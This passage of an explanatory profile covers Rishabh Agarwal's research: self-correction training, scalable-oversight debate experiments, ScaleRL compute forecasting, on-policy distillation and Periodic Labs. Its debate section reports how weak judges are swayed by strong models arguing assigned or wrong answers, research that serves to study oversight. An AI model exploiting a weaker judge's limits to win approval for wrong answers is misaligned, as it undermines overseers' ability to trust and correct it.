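where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Turning a wrong answer into a right one therefore earns 11, and leaving a right answer right earns 1. Spoiling a right answer costs 10.

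After this training, the model scored 60.0% at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. The second score was 23 points above the original model's second attempt, which is the usual comparison. A harder comparison is with a model that the group had trained by RL to answer once, which scored 61.8% at its first attempt. SCoRe's advantage over that model was 2.6 points, and it had to write two answers to get it. The group trained for only one round of correction, and further rounds added little. Agarwal and Kumar had the initial idea, and Kumar and Vincent Zhuang led the work.

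### Debate as a way to supervise stronger models

All of these methods rely on someone knowing the right answer, at least during training. Scalable oversight deals with the harder case, in which a weaker judge has to supervise a stronger AI system. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed having two strong models argue for opposite answers in front of the judge, hoping that a false claim would be hard to defend against an equally able opponent.

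Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this with language models in place of human judges. Agarwal was the seventh of eleven authors, so he probably had a smaller part in it than in the work above. The group compared three arrangements, each with a choice between two answers:

- In debate, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds.
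- In consultancy, one copy argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned to it, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.
- In direct answering, the judge decided alone.

They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of them, each question was about an article that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from it, and a tool checked whether each quotation was genuine. In the other six, which included maths, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

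Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. This is a low bar, since a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time with no opponent is bound to mislead. Direct answering is the more important comparison, because a judge who does as well alone doesn't need the debate. On the text tasks, the result depended on the judge and on whether it could see everything:

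| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, article hidden from judge | Debate compared with direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The left-hand results are easy to explain, because without the article the judge can do little more than guess, and a debate gives it genuine quotations. Judges who read the article did better still. When the judge can see everything the debaters see, a debate can add only reasoning, which the judge has to be able to follow. The group examined 12 logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly after a debate. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case.

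Debate looked better in a more realistic version, in which the strong model chose which answer to defend. The model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. When it argued alone as a consultant, the judge tended to accept its choice even when it was wrong. When an opponent argued against it, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones. If the judge's verdicts were used as a reward, a judge who agreed with everything would reinforce the strong model's mistakes.

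The 2018 proposal calls for training models to debate, which the group didn't do, and a human judge might behave differently. The group calls the results weakly promising. In a related experiment, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026) had one language model challenge another's answers, with no opposing debater. Answers the challenger accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

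## Meta and Periodic Labs, 2025–2026

Agarwal moved from Google DeepMind to Meta in April 2025 and stayed for about five months. In his farewell post on X, which New India Abroad dates to August 25, he described his team's work on post-training, the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. The team had brought an 8-billion-parameter model close to the performance of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger Chinese reasoning model. It had also used synthetic data to prepare models for RL and improved its on-policy distillation methods.

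### The superintelligence offer

Meta was reorganising its AI research while he was there. At the end of June, Fortune (2025) reported on the overhaul and on Mark Zuckerberg's claim that Meta's data centres uniquely positioned it to build superintelligence. The new Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, included TBD Lab, a small group working on large models.

Zuckerberg invited Agarwal to join the new lab and offered him millions of dollars in stock and salary, according to *New lab lures AI talent* (Metz, 2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Bangkok Post. Agarwal called Zuckerberg and Wang's pitch "incredibly compelling" but turned it down. He wrote that he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk" and was following Zuckerberg's own advice that "the biggest risk you can take is not taking any risk".

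The American Bazaar wrongly reported that Agarwal had joined Meta's superintelligence team five months earlier. He had joined Meta then, before the superintelligence lab existed. The article also said he was leaving a "million dollar job", but in July 2026 he put the offer at "an order of magnitude higher than $1 million", which would mean roughly $10 million.

Whether Agarwal ever belonged to Meta's superintelligence lab depends on whether the term covers the wider organisation or only TBD Lab. A Meta spokesman said he was in the wider organisation but not in TBD Lab, a distinction that The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) dismisses as hair-splitting. Agarwal wrote of deciding "not to continue with" TBD Lab. The reorganisation probably moved him into the wider organisation with other existing staff, and he then declined a place in TBD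 Lab. The Decoder also speculated about friction over pay or technical direction, but he mentioned neither in his post.

### Forecasting the results of RL

The main paper from Agarwal's time at Meta, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), came out in October 2025, after he had left, and later appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference. It lists him as last author, gives his affiliation as Periodic Labs, and notes that he did the work at Meta.

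Developers can forecast the results of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They train small versions of the model, fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger budgets. They had no comparable method for RL, although they were spending far more on it than before. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to train R1-Zero, and OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Without a forecast, researchers can find out whether a training method works at scale only by paying for the full run, which few universities can afford.

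The group trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with answers that a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions. Training then made a solution more likely if it had done better than the average of the 16, and less likely if it had done worse. Every 100 steps, the group measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted this curve to the results:

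R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Two hypothetical training methods both start at 0.30 and have B = 2. The first has a ceiling of 0.60 and gets halfway there in 4,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.65 but takes 8,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

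| GPU-hours | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 8,000 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 16,000 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 32,000 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 64,000 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

A lab that stopped at 8,000 GPU-hours would choose the first method, which would be the worse choice for a large budget. Khatri and colleagues hoped to predict such a crossing by fitting the curve. They therefore preferred design choices that raise A, and used B and C_mid to decide between options with similar ceilings.

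Pre-training forecasts usually rely on a power law, here A − D/C^B with a constant D. The group's S-shaped curve takes the same form at high compute but differs at lower compute. A power law fitted to the first half of the group's longest run predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-shaped curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

### What raises the ceiling

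Many of the design choices concern a delay in the training system. In a typical run, 64 GPUs generated solutions and 16 others updated the model. By the time a solution reached the second group, the model had changed, so the training was slightly off-policy. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each token by a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the copy that generated it. Very large ratios make training unstable. The popular algorithm DAPO drops a token from the update once its ratio has moved too far in the direction that training is pushing it. CISPO, from the company MiniMax, caps the ratio but keeps the token.

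The ratio is also sensitive to rounding. The software that generates solutions and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, even when the model hasn't changed. Calculating the last layer in 32-bit precision reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

The group combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL. All of its parts existed already.

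| Design choice | Setting in ScaleRL | Effect in the first tests |
|---|---|---|
| Link between writing and training | PipelineRL: new weights go to the writing GPUs at once, even in the middle of a solution | Much faster; ceiling similar or slightly higher |
| Loss | CISPO | Much higher ceiling than DAPO |
| Precision of the last layer | 32-bit | Ceiling up from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Averaging of the loss | By problem | Highest ceiling of three options |
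| Scaling of the rewards | Across the whole batch | Little difference |
| Problems with all 16 solutions right or all wrong | Leave out of the update | Higher ceiling |
| Problems the model solves at least 90% of the time | Drop from later passes | Higher ceiling |

ScaleRL also interrupts long reasoning with a phrase telling the model that time is up. Replacing the interruptions with a penalty for long answers brought no improvement.

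The first tests added each change to a fairly weak starting algorithm. The group then removed one component at a time from ScaleRL and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings were all within about 0.02 of each other, and the versions differed mainly in speed. Going back to DAPO, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but left the ceiling about the same. So most of these changes raise the ceiling only when other parts of the system are weak, and in a good recipe they mostly save time.

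The group kept all of them to protect against instability. The precision fix made almost no difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under ScaleRL, but it helped a larger one.

A larger model, larger batches, and longer solutions (up to about 32,000 tokens, from 14,000) also raised the ceiling of ScaleRL itself. Larger batches and longer solutions both slowed early progress, so they would have looked worse in a short test. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors later updated to cover ScaleRL, ranks model size as the most effective of the three changes.

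The margin of 0.02 comes from three runs of ScaleRL, whose ceilings varied by at most 0.015. Khatri and colleagues cite Agarwal's 2021 paper on how much RL results vary, but three runs are too few by that paper's standard, so small differences between the versions could still be due to chance. Each run took 16,000 GPU-hours, which probably explains why they did only three.

### The largest run

The longest run trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, out of more than 400,000 for the whole project. The group fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because early training follows a different pattern. The second half of the run stayed close to the forecast. A fit to the entire run gave a ceiling of 0.655, compared with the predicted 0.645.

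The forecast was accurate, but it covered only one doubling of compute and took 50,000 GPU-hours to make. The run on Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model, was a harder test. The group fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results up to 45,000. Scout also surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

ScaleRL had a higher ceiling than the group's versions of four published recipes, including DeepSeek's and MiniMax's. The forecasts worked for the stable recipes, but many RL methods break down before reaching their predicted ceiling. The group's own starting algorithm became unstable at around 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its solutions ran past the length limit. A curve fitted before that point can't predict the breakdown.

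The curve also predicts success only on problems like those in training. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the score on the held-out problems kept rising. Each fit applies to one model and one set of training data, so a developer can't use it to predict how much a bigger model would help. Most of the experiments were in maths, but one joint run on maths and programming also followed the curve. The group left agents that act over many steps to later work. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of how to divide the compute RL uses to generate answers, cites the ScaleRL paper and acknowledges Agarwal's feedback.

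### On-policy distillation spreads

The 2023 method by Agarwal and his co-authors, in which the teacher grades the student's own text token by token, became much better known in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 team compared it with RL on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems:

| Training of the Qwen3 model | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | Not reported |
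| The same, followed by RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

The score was higher with a tenth of the compute. This prompted Kevin Lu, at the startup Thinking Machines Lab, to try to reproduce the result in October 2025. His post, *On-Policy Distillation*, describes the work as an extension of the papers by Agarwal's group, the MiniLLM group and the Qwen3 team.

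Lu's version is simple enough to explain some of the method's popularity. Many RL programs already compare the model with an older copy of itself to stop it drifting too far. Lu replaced the older copy with the teacher and used the difference in probabilities as the reward. This can be a one-line change to the code. The teacher only has to score the student's text, which takes much less computation than generating its own.

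He started with a Qwen3 model that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after ordinary training on 400,000 examples. On-policy distillation raised it to 70% in about 150 steps. Lu estimated that ordinary distillation would have needed about 2 million examples to get there, which would make the on-policy method 9 times cheaper if the examples already exist and 30 times cheaper if the teacher has to write them. (He didn't train on the 2 million examples. He extended the trend from the smaller run, so the savings are only as good as that extrapolation.)

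In another experiment, Lu trained a model with RL for 70 steps and then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute. That saving applies to copying a skill the teacher has already learned. Like the Qwen3 comparison, it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

Thinking Machines also used the method to repair a model. Lu fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and general chat. The model learned about the company but became worse at following instructions. He then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B, using prompts that had nothing to do with the documents:

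| Model | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After fine-tuning | 36% | 79% |
| After on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The model regained almost all of its instruction-following ability and kept the new knowledge. A developer could alternate the two steps to keep a model up to date.

The experiments also suggest that the method fails when the student never produces a useful idea, because the teacher can only grade and reinforce what the student writes. Lu therefore used ordinary fine-tuning first to teach the student the company documents. Training also needs much larger batches when the student starts far from the teacher.

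A low penalty from the teacher does not mean that an answer is right. In one example, a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, the student did the arithmetic but did not account for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the phrases that began the mistake but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from the reasoning before it.

### Periodic Labs

Agarwal left Meta to join Periodic Labs as a researcher, not a founder. Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk founded the San Francisco Bay Area startup in 2025 to build AI for research in physics and chemistry. Metz counts Agarwal among more than 20 researchers who left Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large AI projects to join. Many of them, Metz reports, gave up tens of millions of dollars or more.

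He had already published with both founders, with Fedus in 2020 and with Cubuk in 2023. All three had worked at Google Brain, and Agarwal and Fedus both earned their doctorates at Mila. Fedus later helped create ChatGPT and led post-training at OpenAI. Cubuk led materials and chemistry research at DeepMind, where he worked on GNoME, a system that predicted large numbers of new stable crystals.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led Periodic Labs' first funding round, of $300 million, as it announced in *Investing in Periodic Labs*. About eight months later, gentic.news reported, citing Forbes, that the company was in advanced talks to raise at least $500 million more. The deal would value it at $7.5 billion, up from $1.3 billion in the first round.

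The company's plan addresses a recurring problem in Agarwal's work on language models, which is where the reward comes from. A program can check a proof or a piece of code, but it can't establish whether a new material superconducts, so someone has to make the material and measure it. Fedus explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, summarised by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了*. In his view, reward models trained on human preferences learn about style and intent but are poor at assessing correctness.

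Fedus argues that published experiments are a weak substitute because papers leave out important details and rarely report failures, and because two groups can get different results from the same procedure. Periodic therefore runs its own laboratory in Menlo Park. Its AI system uses the literature and physics simulations to form hypotheses about which arrangements of atoms are stable and what properties they might have. The laboratory tests these hypotheses and feeds the results, including failures, back into the system.

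Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* identifies a high-temperature superconductor as the company's main goal. The first laboratory makes materials from powders, a cheap method that works for many solids. The company first had its scientists wear cameras to record what they intended as well as what they measured. They disliked this, and now make voice notes and upload their lab notebooks.

The laboratory soon produced more data than the scientists could interpret. In September 2026, Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, which helps with one part of that work by interpreting X-ray diffraction patterns. These patterns reveal how the atoms in a sample are arranged. Neon has about a trillion parameters and was post-trained on data from the laboratory. It scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built for the task.

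Post-training is Agarwal's field, though his role in Neon is unclear. While at Periodic, he has also continued to publish, with 2026 papers that include *Learning, Fast and Slow*, and in October he spoke at COLM, a conference on language models.
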